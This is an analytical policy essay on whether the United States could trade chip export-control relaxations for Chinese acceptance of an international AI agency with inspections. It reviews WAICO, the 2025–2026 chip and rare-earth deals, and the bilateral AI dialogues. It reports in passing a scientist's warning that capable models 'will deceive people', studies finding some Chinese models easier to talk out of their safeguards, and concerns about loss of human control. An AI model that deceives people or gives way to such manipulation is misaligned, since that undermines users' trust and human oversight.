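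The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) approved it on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision with no reservation, which made China the first to ratify. *Global AI Governance Is About Action* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, presented this speed as a sign of commitment and complained that developing countries have far too little say in AI governance. The Foreign Ministry says its priority for WAICO is practical cooperation with those countries.

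In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová writes that WAICO mostly brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries. She expects it to win Beijing more partners, more support at the UN and more users for Chinese models. Those benefits would explain why China set it up without being offered anything in return, but they give little reason to expect that Beijing would accept an inspectorate on the same terms.

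### Access to technology as a right

Blablová also observes that WAICO treats governance largely as spreading AI to states that lack it. American proposals for an agency usually start from the dangers of AI, while Chinese proposals give at least as much attention to the risk of being denied access to it.

The idea goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which China (2025) submitted again to a UN panel two years later. The initiative gives equal weight to development and security. China asserts in it that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The phrase plainly covers the chip controls, though the initiative does not name the United States. China's July 2025 action plan, printed in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes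 AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind".

A Chinese negotiator who holds this view would see chip licences as Washington ending a wrong, and inspections as a new burden China accepted to get something it was already owed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at a Shanghai think tank, comes close to this position. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. They object to the present licences because American laboratories must test the chips, Washington takes a share of the revenue, and accepting these terms could amount to recognising American authority over the supply chain.

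The same authors call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. Beijing might therefore raise chips in a safety negotiation even if Washington tried to keep them out. But the authors predict technical talks on one issue at a time rather than a single sweeping deal.

There is also a practical argument for linking chip controls to AI governance. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leading chips are scarce in China for safety evaluation as well as for training and inference. Chinese officials could reasonably answer a request for more testing by asking for the hardware to do it.

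Claiming a right seems to affect the form of a deal more than whether a deal is possible. Iran claimed a right to enrich uranium and still accepted limits on it, and in the 1990s China traded promises about missiles for relief from sanctions it considered illegitimate. Moscow rejected the terms of the 1974 US trade law partly because they were public and one-sided, and Beijing would probably also refuse a text in which China alone had to earn its chips by good behaviour. It might accept one in which every member of an agency admits inspectors and every member in good standing can buy chips. The nuclear system works roughly like that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA both promotes the technology and inspects it, whereas WAICO's role is only to promote AI.

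### What each rung would cost Beijing

The possible commitments range from regular talks to binding limits on training. Each could reduce Beijing's secrecy, slow its AI development, or weaken its control over its own companies. The ratings below are judgements.

| Rung | Secrecy | Speed | Control over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular talks | None | None | None |
| 2. Incident notification | Low | None | Low |
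| 3. Shared testing standards | Low | Low | Moderate |
| 4. Declared data centres | High | None | Moderate |
| 5. Inspections | Very high | Low | High |
| 6. Binding limits on training | Very high | High | High |

Chinese officials have asked for most of what the first two rungs contain. President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for early warning and emergency response systems, and the 2025 action plan supports sharing information about AI safety risks. Beijing would give up little by making either commitment, since each government would decide which incidents to report. China would be least likely to disclose the accidents most important to know about, such as one in a military laboratory.

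China would also give up fairly little by accepting shared testing standards. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, so foreign testers need no permission. China would face some embarrassment, since Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to talk out of their safeguards than comparable Western ones. Beijing would also have to share the decision about what counts as a dangerous model, which it now makes alone. The action plan nevertheless proposes a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, and WAICO is meant to align technical standards, so China probably prefers common tests that it has helped to write.

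Declaring its data centres would be a much bigger concession for China. An honest register would show how many chips Huawei makes, which outsiders can estimate only roughly. It would also list smuggled Nvidia chips and who holds them, which American officials could use to punish the buyers or find the smugglers. BIS could use the register to learn which of its controls were working. Beijing would want some assurance that Washington, the government best placed to use this information against Chinese firms, would not do so. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the action plan proposes such a register.

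They do not propose inspections either. The Chinese state can already enter its companies' data centres when it likes, but inspections would take away its power to keep others out. Foreign inspectors might see military work, or learn how Chinese engineers get good results from weaker chips. National sovereignty is a leading principle of the 2023 initiative, and SESEC also finds it in WAICO's agreement. The principle need not rule out inspections, since a state can consent to them, but officials who dislike the idea could cite it in opposition.

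Binding limits would slow China's AI development, though how much depends on where they are set. A ceiling far above what Chinese laboratories could train would not slow them for some years. Chinese officials have spoken in general terms about keeping the ability to stop. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His position would leave each government free to decide when to do so.

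### Officials, advisers and companies

The quotation from Zhang comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI. MIRI picked statements that show willingness, so they aren't evidence of how common such views are in Beijing. The memo is still useful because it names each speaker, and some speakers can commit China to more than others.

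Officials speak most cautiously. Xi wants AI "always under human control" and wants measures to prevent the loss of that control. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores. Both men called for international rules made by consensus, which cannot bind China without its agreement, and Ding wanted the UN to have the central role.

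Advisers go much further. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a verifiable pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, a demand close to the top rung of the ladder. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua public policy scholar who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, complained in April 2026 that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

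All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in early 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a pivotal moment but sees substantial obstacles for it inside China. CnAISDA gives foreign scientists a recognised body to talk to. It could also argue for restraint from inside the Chinese system, as the Foreign Ministry's arms control specialists did over missile exports in the 1990s.

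Companies have promised the least. In December 2024 Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which commit them to setting up risk management teams, testing their models rigorously and being more transparent. The commitments are self-regulatory, so no outsider checks compliance. A company's researchers may worry about their own models and still not want a foreign inspector to read their training records. The companies want chips, so they could be useful supporters of an exchange, provided that it doesn't require them to disclose their own secrets.

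China's domestic AI rules are better evidence than its speeches, because Chinese companies must spend time and money complying with them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. Developers must register and test their models, and there are strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging ones for AI agents. The early regulations were mainly about controlling information online, so they are clearer evidence that Beijing will restrain its companies than that it fears a catastrophe. The rules also apply chiefly to services offered to the public, so they might not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally, which are among those an international agency would most want to know about.

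### Arms control as a struggle

The strongest evidence of China's reluctance is its record on nuclear arms control. China does not publish the size of its arsenal and has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia on limiting nuclear weapons. In 2020 a senior Chinese arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level, which would have required the United States to scrap most of its warheads. The two governments resumed talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

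Chinese military writers often describe arms control as a form of "struggle". In their view, stronger powers use treaties to lock in their lead and learn about weaker rivals, and a weaker power should use negotiations to protect its own programmes and restrain the other side. A chip exchange could look like a clear case of the stronger power's tactic, because the United States, well ahead in compute, would be asking China to reveal its own compute and perhaps accept a ceiling on it.

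The nuclear comparison may overstate the difficulty. A small nuclear force deters an attack only if some of it would survive, and hiding the missiles helps them survive. A data centre does not need to be hidden to be useful, and its buildings and power lines are visible from space. China has also accepted foreign inspectors where it thought a ban served its interests, as it did for chemical weapons. Its reluctance seems strongest where it is behind, as it is in compute, and believes that openness would help whoever is ahead.

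Military officers may also have more say over inspections than over speeches about AI risk. The diplomats and scientists who discuss that risk with foreigners are mostly not the people who would have to open a site to inspectors. The warnings of Yao or Yi Zeng therefore do not show that Beijing would accept an inspectorate.

### Where chips could change the answer

A concession is useful only if China would refuse without it and accept with it. The earlier example valued relaxed controls at 5 to Beijing and an inspecting agency at -3. The same method can cover other rungs, again with invented numbers. Each rung includes the ones below it.

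| China's commitment, up to | Value to Beijing alone | Share of the relaxation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standards | +1 | None |
| Declared data centres | -1 | 20 per cent |
| Inspections | -3 | 60 per cent |
| Binding limits | -8 | More than all of it |

Trading chips for the first row would waste them, and chips would not be enough to obtain the last. The real numbers are unknown, but the evidence fits this order reasonably well. China has proposed common testing in its own documents and spent diplomatic effort to set up a body that will work on standards. It has not proposed declarations or inspections, and it has refused all transparency about nuclear weapons.

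If Beijing already wanted a testing agreement, it would have good reason to hide this. If Washington offered chips for the agreement, Chinese officials would take them and then expect something in return for the next easy step as well. Sheehan objects for a different reason. He argues that the United States must not let a dialogue on AI become a place where China offers more safety for looser export controls, because safety is hard and a "half-hearted concession" will not achieve it.

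Sheehan is probably right about testing, because a laboratory that tests its models only to satisfy a treaty can choose easy tests that reveal little. The objection is weaker for declarations and inspections, since inspectors can count chips whether or not the owner cares about safety. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and wants each country to make its own AI safer while telling the other what it is doing. Washington can pursue both this approach and a chip trade, as long as it asks for talks and common tests without offering chips and keeps any offer for steps that Beijing would otherwise refuse.

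It is much harder to tell whether Beijing would refuse inspections whatever it was offered, because no American government appears to have made a serious public offer of chips for inspections. Much would depend on which sites inspectors could visit. China might well admit them to a few commercial sites full of American chips, where they would learn little about Huawei or the army. But it would probably lose more by giving them the right to visit any large data centre in the country than it would gain from H200-class chips. Only an offer that included chipmaking equipment might come close to making up for that loss.

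### What Washington would have to accept

China is unlikely to open its data centres to an agency that cannot enter American ones. An American negotiator would therefore need to know what the United States could accept at each level of commitment, and at some levels it would have to give up more than China would.

The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, so a common testing scheme could require them to give foreign evaluators special access, which evaluators don't need for an open-weight Chinese model. Declaring data centres would reveal less new information, because American companies already announce many of their large ones. But the register would also have to include the US government's own computing, or Beijing could fairly ask why it should declare its military sites.

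China and the United States have so far allowed very little outside inspection. As recognised nuclear powers, both let the IAEA inspect only civilian facilities that they have chosen to offer. The United States accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security. An AI agency bound by the same exceptions in both countries could check little beyond a list of commercial data centres. Washington has accepted more when it wanted something badly enough, as when it admitted Soviet inspectors to missile sites under the INF Treaty. But those inspectors were looking for large objects that the treaty banned outright, while inspectors in an AI data centre would be examining machines that the owner is allowed to keep and wants to go on using.

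The Trump administration has framed its talks with China to avoid such questions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that a protocol would make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Researchers at Fudan University, who quote him, point out that this shifts attention away from restraint on either state. Bessent also said that keeping the US lead was "of utmost importance", and that Washington would put American values into its best practices and spread them to the world. A Chinese reader could take that to confirm what the military writers say about arms control.

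Binding limits would put the two positions in conflict. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese one uses 4. A common ceiling of 5 would cut the American run by half and let the Chinese one grow by a quarter, so Washington would lose most of its lead. If each side instead halved its largest run, the Americans would have 5 and the Chinese 2, and Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. A high common ceiling, say 20, would be easier for both to sign because it would restrain neither at first, but the United States would probably reach it sooner.

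## What chip concessions have bought since 2025

Since the start of 2025, Washington has relaxed its technology controls on China four times and reached three understandings with Beijing about AI. China gave minerals and trade terms in exchange for some of the relaxations, but neither government has publicly linked any of them to the AI understandings.

### Changes to the controls

| Period | What Washington did | What China gave |
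|---|---|---|
| April to August 2025 | Blocked sales of the H20, then licensed them for 15 per cent of the revenue | Perhaps faster exports of rare earth magnets; the two governments disagree |
| May to July 2025 | Restricted chip-design software, then lifted the restriction | Faster export licences for rare earths |
| September to November 2025 | Extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, then suspended the extension for a year | A one-year suspension of new rare earth controls, within a larger trade deal |
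| December 2025 | Agreed to license the H200 for 25 per cent of the revenue | Nothing announced |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips | Nothing, since this tightened the controls |

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed its decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over magnets. China's Commerce Ministry said Washington had offered the approval on its own initiative, which would mean China owed nothing for it.

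The magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. The two governments agreed to a tariff truce in May, but Washington accused China of still delaying the licences. Later that month, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China.

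Negotiators met in London in June. China agreed to speed up its licences, and Washington lifted the software restriction on 2 July. Neither government released the full text, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a 'GREAT' Win*, so the exact terms are unknown. Still, the deal is the clearest case of Washington trading chip technology for minerals.

The next dispute began with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by listed ones, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much wider rare earth controls. Some foreign manufacturers would have needed Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value.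 This requirement resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

Trump and Xi settled this dispute in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists four American actions and ten Chinese ones. Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year from 10 November, cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended measures against Chinese shipping. China suspended the October controls, dropped retaliatory tariffs, ended investigations of American chip companies and promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. None of the ten Chinese actions concerned AI. Because the deal was a package, what China gave for the suspended rule can't be separated from what it gave for the tariff cut.

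The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry promised only to suspend the October measures for a year, and the April licensing system stayed in force. The following May, BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reported that China was still tightly restricting some metals, especially yttrium and scandium, which manufacturers use in defence, aerospace and chipmaking.

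On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the sales. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively", but mentioned nothing that China would do in return. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and 25 per cent of that would be about $600 million.

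The H200 decision allowed China to buy a chip it had never been able to buy legally. The other three relaxations only removed restrictions that Washington had imposed earlier the same year, which left Chinese buyers roughly where they had been in January 2025. The H200 decision was therefore the largest relaxation, and Beijing gave the least in return for it.

Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026. The new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. At the same time, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to license chips worldwide. The repeal changed little in practice because the Trump administration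 had declined to enforce the rule since May 2025.

The rule still allows Chinese companies to rent chips in American data centres and to use rented chips abroad to recommend content to their users, according to Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so Washington could still offer some of these licences as a concession in negotiations to renew it.

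### Rare earths as China's counter-leverage

Beijing used its control of rare earths to make new American restrictions harder to sustain. The software restriction lasted less than six weeks, and BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries after 42 days. In both cases Washington was trying to restore mineral shipments, though it probably had other reasons to retreat, including pressure from companies that were losing sales.

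China has been able to offer the same rare earth shipments repeatedly by releasing them slowly. In November 2025 the White House announced that China's controls on them were effectively gone. Six months later, its summit summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), said China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China's Commerce Ministry did not mention rare earths in its own summary, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). In September 2026 the White House said the two sides were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Wu.

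Washington did something similar in the 1980s and 1990s, when it used the same undelivered reactors to seek new promises from China. Chinese officials check whether each buyer has military ties, and this routine screening may explain some of the recent delay.

Minerals are better suited than chips to this sort of pressure. A factory uses up its magnets and has to order more, so Beijing can reduce supply and see the effect within weeks. A data centre can run for years on the chips it already has. China's advantage should shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, but these take years to build.

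Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington imposes no new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. The remote access rule strained that bargain. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures" in response.

In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban after the 2025 meeting in South Korea, but only until 27 November 2026. Xi therefore went into the Shenzhen meeting able to restore the ban by letting the suspension expire.

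### Commitments on AI

| Date | What the two governments agreed | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | To hold one round of talks, in Geneva | No relaxation |
| November 2024 | That humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Tightened 16 days later |
| May 2026 | To start government talks on AI | No relaxation announced |
| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue and open a channel for incidents | No relaxation announced |
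| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and a human role in major military decisions | Tightened three days earlier |

Fudan University researchers recount that the Geneva talks followed an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. The Chinese delegation complained about the controls anyway, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. They did support each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024.

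In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. Neither side was proposing to let software launch nuclear weapons, so the promise required no known change to either side's plans. They did not agree on any way to verify it. BIS added the controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December, so the statement evidently did not lead the United States to pause new controls.

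Talks on AI resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed to them at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the summit mainly covered aircraft, farm goods and minerals, and did not mention AI. It announced a new Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods", a description that would exclude advanced chips. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments' accounts also differed more broadly, with Washington promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine for the whole relationship.

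The September agreement is the best documented, but the American and Chinese accounts of it differ. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established" a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. In the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to establish a dialogue on "AI", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

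The dialogue's name could matter if the incident channel is ever needed. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, and no incident so far has involved such a system. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

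By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised November exchange had taken place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established and the channel as still being set up. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen eight days later, but their meeting lasted only an hour, also covered trade, oil and Iran, and fell short of the exchange between specialists that the September texts seemed to promise.

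Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail in an interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

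If the promise covered any military decision, it would restrict drones that choose their own targets, but if it covered only major operations, it would leave most such weapons alone. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

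### Whether the AI promises depended on chips

The dates suggest that Beijing was not trading promises about AI for looser chip controls. It made the nuclear statement just before one tightening of the controls and the Shenzhen promises just after another. It also got no public concession on chips for the September agreement, even though Chinese state media and commentators were presenting the talks as Washington's idea, according to Asia Times (2026).

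However, the same people were negotiating about AI and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September exchange on AI took place during the economic and trade consultations before the summit. Bessent led the American side, and he could have made an unwritten offer of restraint on chips in return for a dialogue. The H200 licences may also have improved relations enough to make the May agreement possible. That improvement seems less likely to have been essential, because Biden got the nuclear statement without offering anything similar.

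The missing November exchange could be evidence that new chip restrictions can interrupt China's participation. Beijing may have postponed it because of the remote access rule, just as it suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. But officials may also have been late, or have met without announcing it.

The evidence supports a fairly modest conclusion, since there are only five AI commitments and four relaxations to compare, and most of the negotiations are secret. When Washington withdrew some of its recent restrictions, China gave concessions on minerals and trade terms in return. For the H200, the one large relaxation, the US government took a share of sales revenue. China's promises about AI apparently demanded so little of Beijing that it made them without getting chips in return.

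### What this implies for the price of an agency

Washington should not offer chips for talks, incident notification or general statements about human control, because it has already obtained all of these without doing so. But it should not infer that China would accept an agency with inspectors in exchange for no concessions, or even small ones. The Chinese government could have signed everything in the second table whether it was willing to admit inspectors or would never consider it, so the signatures are very weak evidence of which is true.

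A government can sign the military promise and give up little. An inspector could not tell from outside whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved the software's recommendation, and both armed forces have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge. Data centre inspections, by contrast, would expose secrets that Beijing now keeps, and China has made no comparable concession on AI in the last three years.

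China did not refuse an agency in these agreements, because Washington does not seem to have asked for one. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". American policy therefore explains the absence of an agency at least as much as Chinese reluctance does.

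Washington would probably have to concede more to get an agency, because Beijing could offer minerals in exchange for chips instead. In the earlier example, each government would gain 2 by trading relaxed controls for the agency. Suppose that steady mineral exports were worth as much to Washington as the agency, but left Beijing only 1 worse off instead of 3. Washington would gain 2 from either exchange, but Beijing would gain 4 by trading minerals, so Beijing would offer those.

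Washington could still hold out for inspectors, but it would have to refuse an equally good mineral deal, possibly while American factories were short of magnets. It might do better to trade tariff cuts for minerals, as it partly did in 2025, and keep chip concessions for negotiations over the agency. Beijing would probably resist separating the two negotiations. Guo's complaint about the remote access rule suggests that China thinks it has already obtained a freeze on new technology restrictions in exchange for its minerals. If so, it is unlikely to admit inspectors in return for Washington's promise not to tighten the controls further.

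## Whether controls give more leverage kept or traded

If Beijing refused to admit inspectors in return for a freeze on new controls, Washington could tighten the controls until China feared being left far behind, or offer to relax them. American analysts disagree about which would work better, and some want to keep chips out of AI talks.

### The case for keeping the controls

Just before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, called for narrow talks on safety combined with "maximum pressure". He argues that China will not accept effective limits while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. Tighter export controls, he says, could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China saw the gap growing quickly and regarded American AI as a profound threat, it would probably want a deal even if it constrained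 the United States only modestly. China would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help the United States detect and respond to violations.

The extra months would matter a great deal if AI kept improving quickly. McGuire describes AI models as hacking weapons and writes that their capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a country's models would be four times as capable as its rival's with an eight-month lead, about 23 times with an 18-month lead, and 64 times with a 24-month lead.

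McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue, so China's reward for accepting limits would be some restraint by the United States rather than chips.

*2028* (2026), a policy memo from the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case. It estimates that tighter controls, together with action against distillation, might secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends.

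### Whether fear of losing makes China agree

McGuire's main evidence about Chinese motives is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. According to The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the chip controls. The refusal shows that Beijing wanted relief, but not that tighter controls would have made it accept limits. China also doesn't always make chips a condition for talking. The two presidents agreed to new talks at their May 2026 summit, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, cited in a Brookings commentary, said chip controls were not a major topic there.

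Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the American lead helped bring about the talks. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC that the two governments would not be having the same discussions if China were so far ahead. But talks are the smallest commitment China could make, and it had been asking for them.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, takes almost the opposite view to McGuire, arguing that China already strongly favours arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat while American companies obey the rules. Both views could be right about different agreements. China has proposed general international rules but not inspections. If it does intend to cheat, falling further behind would make it more eager to sign an agreement but no more willing to comply.

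A wider gap could also make China less willing to sign. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the 19th century, and Chinese officials remain wary of deals that could slow the country's development or keep it in second place.

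The Cold War gives some support to both McGuire and Zhao. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Although it was far behind, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and it tested its own bomb three years later. It was still well behind in 1963, when it agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. It signed SALT only in 1972, after it had largely caught up in long-range missiles.

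McGuire attributes the 1963 agreements to the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, which showed both governments firsthand how close they could come to catastrophe. If he is right, the agreements are better evidence for the effect of shared fear than of falling behind. He reasonably rejects waiting for an equivalent crisis in AI, since nobody could be sure of surviving it unharmed. But his historical case does not show that pressure could substitute for a crisis.

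### Whether tighter controls widen the gap

McGuire does not show how he calculated a lead of 18 to 24 months. He wants to close every remaining route by which China gets American chips or chipmaking technology. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses only one of those routes, so his policy is mostly untried. Anthropic's estimate depends partly on stopping distillation, which chip controls affect only indirectly. Neither figure therefore measures what tighter chip controls would achieve alone.

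Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get round the controls, and developers can improve their models with better algorithms and by using hardware more efficiently. Chatham House also argues that countries gain from using AI, which often requires only smaller models. Anthropic's answer on algorithms is that researchers need compute to discover better ones, so a chip shortage slows that progress too. This answer is partly persuasive, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

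Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expected the controls to slow China but not stop it from eventually having very powerful AI. They point out that ten times as much compute gives much less than ten times the performance, so a large American advantage in chips may produce a smaller one in models. Still, a delay of a year or two might be enough time to negotiate an agreement. McGuire's plan requires Beijing to believe that the gap will last, though the gap need not be permanent.

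The controls could encourage China to build an independent chip industry, which would make them useful for less time. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how much this matters depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens within two years, as Anthropic expects, China will not have time to replace American suppliers. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding expects from the history of technologies such as electricity, the United States might use up its leverage early and face a self-sufficient China later.

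### Whether a leader would accept limits

A larger lead would also make the agency less valuable to Washington. In the earlier example, the agency was worth 6 to Washington, largely because it would reduce the danger from Chinese AI. With China two years behind, that danger would be smaller for a while. Limits on both countries would also restrict the United States more, because its systems would be more advanced. Washington might therefore have the most leverage when it had the least reason to use it to get an agency.

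McGuire mentions only "modest constraints" on the United States and doesn't say what they would be. Allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres would probably be more than a modest constraint. The 1946 proposal shows that a leading country can offer to restrict itself, but the United States intended to keep its bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first.

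Anthropic's argument about racing suggests that a leading country would find restraint easier, since its companies could test for longer without losing their position. But a country two years ahead could slow down without a treaty. It would need China's agreement mainly if it wanted to slow down long enough that China might catch up. The memo envisions democracies using their lead to set rules for AI, which is different from letting foreign inspectors check whether Americans follow them.

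Ding also doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor in a race knew only its own capability. Adding competitors made the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but safer at higher ones. The result doesn't show which case applies to the United States and China, but it means Anthropic's claim needs more support than the observation that competition makes companies hurry.

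### The case for trading the controls

Sebastian Mallaby supported the controls in January 2023 and later changed his mind. In May 2026 he told The Wire China that China was only six months behind, so the controls had slowed it without keeping it from powerful AI. He would not give them up unilaterally, but if loosening them helped secure an agreement on AI safety, it would be "a trade worth considering".

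Mallaby wants both governments to review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop companies from publishing powerful open-weight models. He is mainly worried about criminals and terrorists, but such rules would also restrict Chinese companies, many of which win users by giving their models away, so China would be making a real concession. The open-weight ban would be easy to check without inspectors, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model.

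The Wire China's interviewer raised the possibility that China might restrict its most dangerous models anyway. Mallaby replied that Beijing could keep such a model off the Chinese internet but still allow its export if it thought the damage would fall on the West. If so, Washington should trade any easing of chip controls for limits on model exports, rather than for restrictions that Beijing wants for its own security.

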